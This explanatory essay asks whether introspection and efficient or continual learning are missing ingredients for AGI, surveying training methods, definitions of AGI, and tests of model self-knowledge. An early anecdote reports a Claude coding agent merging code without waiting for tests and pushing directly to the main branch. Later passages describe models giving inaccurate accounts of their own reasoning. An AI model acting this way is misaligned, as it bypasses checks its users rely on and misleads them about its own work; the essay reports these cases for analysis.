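# Whether introspection and efficient training algorithms are missing ingredients for artificial general intelligence

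## What the claim says, and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that would match people across the range of cognitive tasks, though definitions differ over which tasks count and which people to compare it with. The systems that come closest today are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train them further to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. These models have improved quickly, but some researchers argue that more improvement of the same kind won't lead to AGI, because the models lack two abilities that people rely on constantly: monitoring their own thinking so they can change approach when it goes wrong, and learning something new from little experience.

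A complaint in Meiklejohn's *Memory Isn't Learning* (2026) illustrates the alleged lack of self-monitoring. He used Anthropic's model Claude as an agent to edit and publish an app's code. The agent merged a change without waiting for the automated tests, and apologised when he pointed this out. It had made the same mistake before but had not saved a note about it, although it had a memory system for such notes. It then put a change straight onto the main copy of the code, apologised again, and saved a note against doing so. Meiklejohn thought it should already have had that note, and expected it to ignore the note next time.

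A model can also know the right action but take the wrong one within a single session. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) calls this the "knowing-doing gap" and measures it by having a model choose among options with unknown payoffs. A standard rule for such choices is to pick the option with the highest score, which is its average payoff so far plus a bonus that shrinks the more often it has been tried. The experimenters ask the model to write out the rule, compute the scores and act on them. They count the model as knowing if its scores are highest for the right option, and as doing if it then picks that option.

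Such a gap has several possible causes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three for a similar mismatch in how models reason about other people's beliefs: the model lacks the ability, it has the ability but does not use it unprompted, or it has the relevant information, but that information isn't linked to its choice of action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) accordingly estimates separately what a model represents about its situation, how it values each action and what it does. Meiklejohn's story also allows a simpler explanation, that nothing from the earlier session carried over. That would be a failure of learning and would have little to do with self-knowledge.

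A model's learning is usually compared with a growing child's. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight, and training adjusts these weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network works through text and at each step gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that did come next. The penalty is about 4.6 if *p* is 0.01 and about 0.7 if *p* is 0.5. The program adjusts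 the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this process over the whole body of text.

Few developers publish their full training recipes. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the full recipe for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. It then trained them on another 100 billion, chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and on 50 or 100 billion more to help them handle long documents. These stages took about 47 days for the larger model, which has 32 billion weights, and the remaining stages took about nine.

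In those remaining stages, the model first imitates example answers and learns from pairs of better and worse ones. It is then trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task, usually many times, and training reinforces the attempts that pass an automatic check. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines the method by its use of a fixed rule for this check, instead of a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

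Pretraining gives a model something to learn from at every token, whereas reinforcement learning on checkable tasks may take thousands or even millions of tokens to yield a single bit, pass or fail, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Patel stresses that the model must also already have some chance of reaching the right answer, or there is no success to reinforce. Even so, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from these later stages of training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from size alone. Much of that extra computation goes into a chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. A chain of thought may include a remark that the present approach is failing, which can look like self-monitoring.

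Once a developer releases a model, its weights normally stay fixed, but a user can still teach it something for the length of a conversation. If a user tells a model that "blue form" means an expenses claim in a certain office, it can then use the phrase correctly. This is called in-context learning. It changes the model's input text and its activations, the temporary numbers that the network computes from that text, but leaves the weights unchanged. A new conversation starts without the definition unless a person or some software supplies it again. Saved notes, like those Meiklejohn's agent kept, are one way to do that.

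Continual learning means that a model keeps learning during use and that the changes last. Developers do revise models after release, by training them further or connecting them to databases of recent facts, but that differs from a model learning from its own work. Some people propose that a long enough context could substitute for continual learning. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* expresses doubt that this will work for large projects, because long contexts are expensive and because people can set memories aside, revive them and consolidate them in ways that models cannot. The essay also suggests that examples in a prompt may mostly help a model recall ideas from its training, in which case in-context learning would be a poor guide to how well the model handles new ideas.

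### Metacognition, introspection and consciousness

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) gives judging one's own uncertainty as an example of monitoring, and switching strategy because of that judgment as an example of control. A student who notices that she keeps repeating the same steps in a proof is monitoring her thinking. She exercises control only if she then tries something else. An agent that accurately describes its error and then repeats it seems to monitor its thinking without controlling it. Liu and colleagues add that the field has no agreed definition of metacognition for language models, and that many papers use the word for little more than a model revising its own draft.

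*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) distinguishes two aspects of monitoring, calibration and sensitivity. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 75% confidence are right 75% of the time. It is sensitive if its confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and gets 60% of them right is perfectly calibrated but has no sensitivity, so its confidence doesn't help identify which answers to recheck.

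Introspection is narrower than metacognition. It means reporting one's own internal states by accessing them, rather than by inferring them from outside cues. Researchers disagree about how strictly to define "access". Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, require only that the report be accurate and causally connected to the state. By that definition, a model can introspect, in a minimal sense, by rereading its own sober prose and concluding that its temperature (a setting that controls how random its word choices are) must be low.

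Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, would not count that as introspection. He too requires accuracy and a causal link, but the link must be internal and not run through the model's written output. The model must also register the fact about its own state before or while it reports it. Otherwise, a model in which someone has artificially stimulated the idea of love might say "I am thinking about love" merely because "love" had become the most likely word to finish the sentence.

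Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for a report to count as introspection. The report must depend on privileged access, meaning information about the system's state that an observer with the same inputs lacks. It must also come from second-order computation, meaning a representation that is about another representation. They show why privileged access is not enough with the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passes a threshold. The rule could be reliably right because it responds to that internal quantity, without monitoring anything as its own state.

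None of these definitions involves consciousness. Comșa and Shanahan write "internal states" where others write "mental states" to avoid implying it, and Lindsey leaves subjective experience aside. The claim about AGI can also leave consciousness aside, since it concerns what a system can do. The claim may not need introspection in any strict sense either. Steyvers and Peters note a common view that human metacognition relies on something like privileged access, but a coding agent can correct its course using only outside evidence, for example by rerunning its tests and abandoning its plan when they fail.

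### Sample efficiency, compute efficiency and continual learning

Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Compute efficiency is how little computation it needs. People often call both "efficient training", but one can improve while the other gets worse. For example, one method of training a program to translate a minor language might need less text than another method, but more computation, to reach the same test score.

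| Version | Sentence pairs needed | Passes over them | Hours of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Faster code | 1,000,000 | 1 | 500 |
| More passes | 250,000 | 8 | 2,000 |

Faster code doubles compute efficiency without changing sample efficiency. Extra passes over the data cut the amount of data needed to a quarter but double the computation. Neither change enables continual learning. If a user corrects a mistranslated word on Monday, the program will get it wrong again on Tuesday. Another version might learn continually by adjusting its weights every night from the day's corrections, but still need hundreds of corrections for each word. Second Thoughts observes that continual learning and sample efficiency depend on each other in practice, because a single job supplies so little data that only a sample-efficient learner could learn much from it.

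Repeated passes over the same data raise the question of whether to count only distinct examples or all the practice a system gets. In the discussion around *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, one side treats repetition as a real gain in sample efficiency. A respondent agrees for anyone with plentiful computing and scarce data, but argues that the total amount of practice still matters for understanding what sort of learner the system is.

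Sample efficiency also depends on the learner's prior, which is what it knows or assumes before it meets the task. Patel's teenager, who learns to drive in about 20 hours, has already had some sixteen years of practice at seeing and moving. Similarly, a language model may need trillions of tokens to train and then learn a new format from three examples in a prompt, so anyone judging its sample efficiency has to specify whether they mean training or learning from a prompt.

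### Three premises

To call either ability a missing ingredient for AGI is to assert three things about it:

1. Necessity: a system without the ability cannot be an AGI.
2. Absence: current systems lack it.
3. Persistence: more scale and ordinary engineering will not supply it.

Some people hold all three views. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes data efficiency and continual learning among the problems research must solve before AGI, says language models have made no progress on them, and dismisses scaling as a way forward.

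One can accept any one of the premises without accepting the others. One can think that AGI must be able to introspect but that nothing is missing, because ordinary training has already provided the ability; *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) argues that introspective abilities emerge from standard training without anyone aiming for them. One can agree that today's models learn too slowly, but expect larger ones to do better and doubt that AGI depends on faster learning. It is also consistent, though odd, to accept only persistence, by holding that scaling could never have produced efficient learning, that some newly invented method already has, and that AGI could manage without it.

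Actual positions are usually more mixed. Patel holds that models lack human sample efficiency and that scaling the current kind of model cannot close the gap. But he leaves necessity open, because a company can spread the cost of very wasteful training over billions of sessions of use. Steyvers and Peters think better metacognition could help AI towards general intelligence, for instance by steering learning towards gaps in the system's knowledge, which is a much weaker claim than necessity. They also regard metacognition as something training can improve, which counts against persistence.

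"Ordinary engineering" is the least precise phrase in the three premises. Here it covers larger models, more data, refinements of existing training methods and software around the model, but not a new principle of learning. People will disagree about whether a given advance counts. A skill is also distinct from the ability to acquire skills. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments to teach models to navigate a web browser or make financial models in Excel. Such training can teach a model those skills without making it better at learning new ones.

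An argument that introspection is a missing ingredient can also change what "introspection" means between premises. The case that it is necessary mostly concerns metacognition in a practical sense, which is catching errors and acting on them by any method. The case that it is absent often concerns introspection in the strict sense of Singh and colleagues, who conclude that the evidence for it is insufficient, which does not show that models lack it. Even if the practical kind is necessary and the strict kind is absent, it does not follow that either is a missing ingredient.

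Different evidence bears on each premise. Necessity depends partly on conceptual argument, but the record of AI systems at work also counts, because if a system does a job well without the ability, the job did not require it. Researchers can test whether introspection is absent by questioning a model about itself, or by concept injection, which adds the internal pattern for a chosen concept to the model's activations to see whether the model reports it. For sample efficiency, they can compare quantities of training data and set unfamiliar tasks with only a few examples. Persistence is a prediction, so the evidence for it is less direct. It includes the pace of past improvement, experiments that try to draw more learning from the same text, and scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size and its amount of training data. Surveys of experts can cover any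 of the premises and record how informed people weigh the other evidence.

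## Arguments that general intelligence needs these two abilities

Most arguments that AGI needs self-monitoring or efficient learning start from how people work. People use the ability for a certain kind of work, and models lack it and do that work badly, so a model would need the ability to do the work well. The last step is doubtful because a machine may do the same work differently, as aircraft fly without flapping their wings. In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell wrote that chess involves planning, evaluation, redefining the situation and several kinds of learning. But in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through possible moves and replies. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet concludes from this history that people use those abilities to play chess but that chess doesn't require them.

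Chess, however, is a single task with fixed rules. A collection of shortcuts like Deep Blue's might fail at tasks nobody had prepared for, which an AGI would also have to handle. To argue that an ability is necessary, one therefore has to show that nothing else would work across the whole range of tasks, which is much harder than showing that the ability is useful.

### Conscious attention and teaching

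One argument for self-monitoring starts from the weaknesses of language models in early 2025. They planned poorly, coped badly with new situations, confused fact with invention, and couldn't build up an understanding of a hard problem while working on it. People seem to need conscious attention for all of these. A driver can follow a familiar route while thinking about something else, but she can't plan an unfamiliar route that way. On this account, conscious attention brings together information from different parts of the mind and applies it to one problem. If models are weak at the tasks for which people need conscious attention, they probably lack anything that does the same job.

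The two lists match only loosely. Tasks that need a person's full attention also tend to be long and unusual, and people rarely write down every step, which would make these tasks hard for any system that learns from text. The weaknesses might also come from poor control over what the model takes into account, which could improve gradually without a new component. And the argument describes how human minds do these tasks, so it is open to the same objection as Newell's view of chess.

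Another argument is that people need introspection to teach mental skills. A teacher has to notice what she does in her head and put it into words, and a student has to turn those words back into a way of thinking. If people couldn't do this, each generation would lose much of what the last one had worked out. This is a reasonable argument that human culture depends on introspection, but a developer can pass on an AI system's skills by copying its trained weights exactly. Every copy will have the same skills, whether or not it can describe them.

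Pretraining may discourage accurate self-description. Suppose someone in a training text is asked how she added 47 and 38, and she replies that she added seven and eight, wrote down the five and carried the one. A model lowers its training loss by predicting that reply, even if it adds numbers by a different method. This is a reason to suspect that models can't introspect, but it has no bearing on whether an AGI would need to.

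### Generating thoughts and judging them

Rafael Harth, in *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* (2025), argues that language models have a thought generator but no thought assessor, so they produce ideas fluently but are bad at telling which ones are worth pursuing.

An old puzzle illustrates the difference. Cut two opposite corners off a chessboard, leaving 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cover the rest? A thought generator can propose one arrangement after another, and each will fail. A thought assessor would notice that this is getting nowhere and that the problem needs a different approach. Every domino covers one black square and one white one. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and no arrangement can work. (The puzzle would be a poor test of a language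 model, which has probably read the solution.)

Repeated attempts and an outside check can sometimes replace this kind of judgment. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. If a program can check the answers, it can pick out the right one, so the model doesn't have to. The method fails if the model makes the same mistake every time, or if there is no quick way to check the answers. In the domino puzzle, a program can easily confirm an arrangement that works, but failed arrangements don't prove that the puzzle is impossible until the program has tried every possible arrangement.

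Many tasks have results that aren't easy to check. No program can determine which of ten research projects will matter, for example, so something has to judge them beforehand. But a second model could do that, or the same model could criticise its own plans as if someone else had written them. Harth makes a good case that a general system needs some way to assess ideas, but doesn't show that it must examine its own internal states to do so.

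A commenter on *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* asks for concrete examples of tasks that models will stay bad at. The commenter says that if Harth means problems that take people long reasoning, such as difficult proofs, models had improved hugely at these within a year and were already not much worse than clever people.

A related argument is that self-monitoring consists of many small habits. Someone working on a complicated question stops now and then to check her progress, recalls her provisional conclusions before changing the subject, and considers how much depends on a claim before accepting it. With practice these habits become automatic, so people hardly notice them and seldom write about them. Text has many examples of grammar, fewer of careful reasoning, and fewer still of people managing their reasoning, so a model that learns from text would learn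 that last skill most slowly. This would explain how a model can have broad knowledge and still make mistakes that a quick check would catch.

If this is right, better habits of this kind would make models much more reliable, but that doesn't show that general intelligence requires them. People need the habits to be automatic because deliberate checking is slow and tiring, whereas a machine that is fast and inexpensive to run could go through an explicit checklist at every step. Developers could also train the habits directly through ordinary engineering, by rewarding a model for catching its own errors on tasks with known answers.

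### Managing one's own learning

Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, apply the idea of self-monitoring to learning. They argue that an AI agent can't keep improving across many kinds of task unless it manages at least part of its own learning. They compare such an agent to an athlete taking up a new sport. She knows she has endurance but lacks agility, works out what the sport demands, and plans her training around that. As she practises, she tracks her progress and notices when she needs a coach.

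They divide this ability into three parts. Metacognitive knowledge covers what the learner can do, what the task requires and which ways of learning are available. Metacognitive planning means choosing what to learn and how. Metacognitive evaluation means judging whether the plan is working and changing it if it isn't. They call the process intrinsic if the agent makes these decisions while it learns, and extrinsic if people fixed them in advance.

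They say that most present systems rely on extrinsic metacognition, and that it can fail in two ways. First, a training loop that works for one task may not work for another. A loop that depends on checking answers may work for mathematics but be no use for learning fine motor skills, so people have to design a new one. Second, a loop that suits a beginner may stop working once the agent improves. In particular, an agent may improve faster at producing answers than at judging them, and a loop in which it marks its own work will then teach it less and less.

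STaR improves a model's reasoning by having it attempt problems with known answers, then training it on the reasoning that led to correct ones. People designed every part of this process, and the model doesn't assess its own abilities or choose how to learn. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game *Minecraft*, keeps track of what it can do, chooses its next task accordingly and stores each new skill as a short program. It did better than versions that followed a curriculum designed by experts, although its method of learning a skill never changed. Generative Agents simulates characters in a small virtual world who reflect on their experiences and use those reflections to plan.

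The Voyager result is the most relevant because it compares tasks chosen by the agent with tasks chosen by people, and it suggests that letting an agent choose can help. The three systems otherwise differ in too many ways for a comparison to show cause and effect, and Generative Agents wasn't designed to improve at solving problems. Liu and van der Schaar call these observations preliminary and say that testing the idea will take systematic studies.

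Liu and van der Schaar's conclusion is also specific to sustained self-improvement with little human supervision, which an AGI might not need. A company could employ engineers to watch a model's progress and redesign its training whenever it stalled, much as companies do now. Liu and van der Schaar themselves suggest that people and agents share the work, warning that an agent in sole charge of its own learning could get stuck in unproductive loops or drift away from human values.

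### Intelligence as efficient learning

The best-known argument that general intelligence requires efficient learning comes from Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. A system's efficiency depends on how much it knew at the start, how much experience it needed, and how far the new situations differed from those it had practised on. Suppose two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and both learn to solve 80% of the levels in a new puzzle game, but one needs 20 practice levels and the other needs 20,000. They are equally skilled at the game, but the first is more intelligent by this definition.

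Chollet adopts this definition because a developer can increase a system's skill without making it more intelligent. The developer can build in knowledge, for example by writing a chatbot's answer to every expected question, or add data. To illustrate adding data, Chollet describes a large table that stores situations from a video game with a good response to each. In a new situation, the program looks up the most similar stored one and copies the response. With enough entries, it could master any game for which a developer can generate unlimited data, but it could handle only situations very similar to those in the table. High skill at a known task is therefore weak evidence of how a system will handle an unknown one.

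His formal version separates an intelligent system from the skill programs it produces. During training, the intelligent system practises a task, receives feedback and generates a skill program for it. The tester then freezes that program and scores it on new situations. When a neural network learns a game, the intelligent system is the training algorithm and the skill program is the finished network. By this division, a released language model with fixed weights looks more like a skill program, even though it can pick up new tasks from a prompt.

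If intelligence is efficient learning, AGI needs some of it by definition. But Chollet offers his definition as a useful guide for research, doesn't claim it is the one true definition, and says that many may be valid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether everything people mean by the word reduces to it. Chollet also treats general intelligence as a matter of degree, so his definition doesn't set a minimum efficiency for AGI. Ruling out today's models on this ground would require adding a threshold, such as learning as efficiently as people do.

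Besides his definition, he has a substantive argument. If nobody can predict what a system will face, nobody can give it the right knowledge or data beforehand, so it has to learn on the spot. How efficiently an AGI must learn would then depend on how much of its work nobody could foresee.

### Spreading the cost of training

Patel points out that a company can spread the cost of wasteful training over billions of sessions. This applies most clearly to common tasks, because a developer can collect examples of them and train a model to do them. A person who had to read every public code repository before she could program competently would never be worth training, because her life would be too short and she could work on only one project at a time. A model can read that much, and many copies of it can then work at once.

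Suppose it costs $10 million to teach a model to prepare a standard tax return. If the model prepares 100 million returns, training adds ten cents to the cost of each. If it costs the same amount to teach the model the peculiar accounts of one small firm, the revenue from that firm has to cover the whole $10 million. It may also be impossible to buy enough data at any price, because only a few examples exist.

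The disagreement therefore depends on how often work presents problems that nobody could have trained for. Patel calls this a question about jobs more than about AI research. He says some jobs, such as bank teller and travel agent, were predictable enough for older software to take over, while others, such as software engineering, bring unfamiliar problems every day. For the second kind, he says, AI companies plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency.

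Under that plan, inefficient learners might invent an efficient one, in which case nobody would need efficient learning to reach AGI. The resulting AGI might still need it to do its work. Patel leaves open whether models without human-level sample efficiency can solve the remaining research problems.

### Learning to learn by imitation

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Steven Byrnes argues that people discussing language models define the problem of continual learning too narrowly, as one of losing track of information, and so propose longer contexts or better notes as the solution. The learning he calls "real" continual learning permanently changes the learner and lets it build new ideas on ones it has just acquired. His examples include AlphaZero, which became an expert at board games by playing against itself, and a person who spends 20 years in a new career. He says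 no set of notes could give a 15-year-old the abilities of a 35-year-old expert without those years of learning.

His main example is a deep Q network, which learns to play Atari video games by trial and error, adjusting its weights as it plays. Suppose a second network, built like a language model, watches the first go from random play to expertise at the game *Breakout* over a million steps. The second network trains by predicting the first one's next move. Developers then freeze the second network's weights and ask it to imitate what it saw.

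To imitate the learning as well as the moves, the second network would have to reproduce the effect of a million changes to the first one's weights using only its temporary activations, because its own weights would stay fixed. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this by searching every possible program for the one it was imitating. A real network can run only the calculations that its structure allows. Byrnes accepts that a language model can imitate a few steps of learning within a prompt, but doubts that it can imitate millions of steps in which each builds on the last.

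He applies this to a man called Joe. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying an introductory branch of mathematics covered in its training text. It can't imitate the process that changed him, at least not well enough to imitate someone who spends years developing a field the text doesn't cover.

Byrnes uses a thought experiment to answer the objection that a language model can write notes as it works and read them back. A model is trained on text with all trace of linear algebra removed, then given a linear algebra textbook in its prompt. He predicts that it could not answer hard questions that go beyond the book. For each token it writes, a model passes information through a fixed number of layers, and information can't go from a later layer back to an earlier one. To understand eigenvectors, a reader must first understand matrices and how to multiply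 them. A model that knew none of this would have to work through the whole chain again for every token. Byrnes thinks it would run out of layers, and that it would understand its own notes no better than the textbook.

A commenter disputes this last point. Each token a model writes goes back into its first layer, so a model could work out an idea in its later layers, write down a simple explanation, and start from that explanation next time. Reinforcement learning could train it to write explanations that suit how it reads. The commenter agrees that current models are bad at this but thinks scaling them up could plausibly fix it. Byrnes replies that such notes are only more textbook material, and that no textbook could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a reader who had never seen a matrix. He adds that nobody has run the experiment. Another commenter points to work by the company Sakana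 AI, which trains a second network to turn a model's recent experience into small changes to its weights. Byrnes doesn't count that as real continual learning either.

Even if Byrnes is right, most of this argument is about persistence. It gives a reason why imitation won't produce a continual learner, but a developer could still build one by writing a suitable learning algorithm, and he expects someone eventually will. He also warns against concluding that language models are stupid or can never reach superintelligence.

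He argues for necessity with a different thought experiment, in which a country of geniuses is sealed off from the world for the equivalent of 100 years. He thinks they would emerge with new sciences and schools of philosophy, and that language models with fixed weights would not, however long their contexts. That may be true, but a century of new science is a high standard for AGI. The commenter who defended notes argues that automating AI research would need little of this learning, because the relevant fields already have well-developed concepts. The example of the 15-year-old sets a more ordinary standard. AGI needs continual learning, or something that does the same job, if it must match what a person can become over a career, but it may not if it only has to match what trained adults can do today.

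### Definitions that decide the question

Some definitions of AGI include one or both abilities, so anyone who accepts such a definition has assumed they are necessary before looking at any evidence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) describes two early uses of the term. In 1997, Mark Gubrud used it for systems that could reason with general knowledge and do almost any job that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg came up with the term independently in 2001, as the title for a book. The book included both abilities in its description of AGI, which was to have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" and be able to learn to solve problems that were unknown when it was created.

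Legg also co-wrote the 2026 paper, which comes from Google DeepMind. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Two are learning and metacognition, and the others are perception, generation, attention, memory, reasoning, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues propose giving AI systems and people the same tests for each faculty, then comparing each system's scores with the range of scores from a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.

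They offer the list as a hypothesis and suggest that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten abilities will probably be unable to do some real tasks that most people can do. They base this on research on human minds, though they think some parts of human cognition probably won't matter for machines. They judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it, and would test it together with its built-in tools, so an agent that caught its mistakes by running software tests could do well on metacognition. Their definition of learning sets no limit on training data, so a model that learned new things quickly would not be marked down for wasteful pretraining.

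Learning and metacognition are also currently among the hardest faculties to score. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, list them among the five faculties with the fewest good tests, and announce a competition to design more.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also lists ten abilities, but a different set. It defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and takes its list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities based on a century of intelligence testing. Each ability counts for 10% of a total score, and 100% means AGI. None of the ten is metacognition. The items closest to it are avoiding made-up facts, worth 4%, and working out an unstated rule from feedback, worth 1%. The amount of training data doesn't affect the score.

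Continual learning does count, under the name of long-term memory storage. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 57% overall and zero on this ability. A model that did everything else perfectly but stored nothing would score 90% and so would not be AGI. But the test questions are less demanding than what Byrnes has in mind. The tasks include recalling the plot of a film from last weekend, or applying a format the user explained earlier in the week. A system could pass by keeping good records and still be unable to build up an understanding of a new field.

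Adding up scores also lets strength in one area make up for failure in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a severe deficit in one ability usually impairs a person's functioning as a whole, and compares models under different rules for combining the scores. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would turn GPT-5's 57% into zero because one of the ten is zero. But the claim about deficits again comes from studies of people. A machine might get around a poor memory more easily than a person can, for example by searching a complete record of its past work.

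*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the definition based on intelligence tests also fails to specify whether a system may have help from prompts. This matters especially for self-monitoring, which loses much of its value if a model checks its work only when told to.

Under economic definitions, a system has general intelligence if it can do most of the work that people are paid for. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish their definition from these, and say that their score doesn't directly predict how much work AI will automate. Under an economic definition, each of the two abilities is necessary only if a large share of paid work can't be done without it, and the need for it may differ from job to job.

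The table applies these definitions to a hypothetical system that does most office work well. The system needed enormous amounts of data to learn each task, relies on outside software to catch its errors, and forgets everything when a session ends.

| Definition | Is self-monitoring required? | Is efficient or continual learning required? | Is the imaginary system an AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet | Not explicitly | Yes, as a matter of degree | It is highly skilled but not very intelligent |
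| Burnell and colleagues | Yes, by any method | Yes, but with no limit on training data | Probably not, because it would do badly on learning |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | Yes, as lasting memory | No, because it could score at most 90% |
| Economic output | Only if the work demands it | Only if the work demands it | Yes, if office work makes up enough of the economy |

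## Behavioural tests of whether models know themselves

For *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic asked Claude how it had worked out that 36 + 59 is 95. Claude described the school method of carrying the one. But the researchers had also traced the calculation inside the model and found that it used a different method. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. Together these gave 95, the only number in the nineties that ends in 5.

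The model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied it with circuit tracing, which follows how patterns inside a network influence one another to produce an answer. The method captures only part of the computation, even for a short prompt, so it may have missed steps that resemble carrying. But Claude's description left out both paths the researchers found. Anthropic suggests that Claude may have been imitating the explanations people write.

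Comșa and Shanahan describe a similar case, in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a six-line poem about elephants and then described its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model has no means of doing. They think it was imitating the way human writers talk about their work.

People do this too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often confabulate, giving plausible but false explanations of their own behaviour without intending to deceive. Singh and colleagues add a finding from memory research that people may rely on how familiar something looks when they judge how well they have learned it. A student who rereads a page and finds it familiar may conclude that she knows it, then fail to recall it in the exam. Some philosophers and psychologists go further and hold that people work out their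 own mental states much as they work out other people's.

People may also give false accounts of their own mental arithmetic, so a false account might not rule out general intelligence. A model that misdescribes how it adds may also have accurate information about itself that it uses in other ways, just as a person who can't explain how she recognises faces may still know which faces she finds hard to recognise. Most tests therefore measure simpler things than explanations, such as whether a model can tell when it is likely to be wrong.

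### Confidence and calibration

Suppose a model answers 50 questions about capital cities and gets 45 right, then answers 50 about the lengths of rivers and gets 15 right. It gives a confidence of 90% for every capital and 30% for every length. Its confidence matches its accuracy in both groups, so it is perfectly calibrated. If it had given a confidence of 90% for all 100 answers, it would have been overconfident by 30 percentage points, because it got only 60 right.

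Its confidence is also fairly sensitive, meaning that it helps separate right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 81% of the time, counting ties as half. But anyone who had seen the model's earlier results could have produced the same confidence figures from the topic of each question. The model may be doing the same, so its good calibration, though useful, doesn't prove introspection.

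Steyvers and Peters report that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, scored about 78% on the same measure of sensitivity in a multiple-choice test and was overconfident. On the same task, people and language models both tend to be overconfident, and their confidence can be about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Larger models tend to do better on both calibration and sensitivity.

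Researchers can measure a model's confidence by asking the model to state it or by reading the probabilities the model gives to possible answers. The probabilities usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than the stated figures do, so the network contains some information about likely errors that is missing from what it writes. Steyvers and Peters suggest that training may partly explain this gap, because developers train models towards answers that people prefer, and people tend to prefer answers that don't express doubt.

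This helps explain why studies disagree about whether models know the limits of their knowledge. A model may seem to judge those limits poorly when it has to state its confidence, and much better when a researcher reads its probabilities. The second result doesn't show that the model monitors itself, because an outside program could read the same probabilities and call for human help when they were low, even if the model never did.

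### Declining to answer

A stated confidence is more convincing if the model acts on it. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon proposes testing this with bets. Suppose a model wins one point for a right answer, loses three for a wrong one, and gets nothing if it declines to answer. If its chance of being right is *p*, answering gains it *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.75. A model that answers is then acting as if it were at least 75% sure, whatever confidence it states. This assumes the model is trying to win as many points as it can and doesn't mind risk.

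Anthropic's tracing also showed how Claude declines some questions. By default, part of the network pushes it to say that it doesn't have enough information. A familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan's, activates a pattern that suppresses this default, and Claude answers. An unfamiliar name, such as "Michael Batkin", doesn't activate the pattern, so Claude declines. If Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person, the name can still suppress the default, and Claude makes something up.

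A model that answers whenever a name is familiar, like a student who mistakes familiarity for knowledge, could do very well on a test full of invented names and badly on one about real people who are only slightly famous. Abstention tests therefore need questions where a familiar name doesn't mean the model has the answer.

*MIRROR* (2026) measures both what models predict about their own performance and what they do. It tests 16 models on 5,000 questions and 597 agent tasks. It estimates that about 56% of agent tasks fail silently when nothing outside the model constrains it. It describes this as a gap between knowing and doing, and reports that an external constraint greatly reduces the failures. If that is right, the models had usable information about their weaknesses but didn't use it unaided, and software around the model could partly compensate.

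Google DeepMind's competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, offered $200,000 in prizes and produced more tests. New tests are useful because many of the good existing ones are public, and Burnell and colleagues warn that models may have trained on them.

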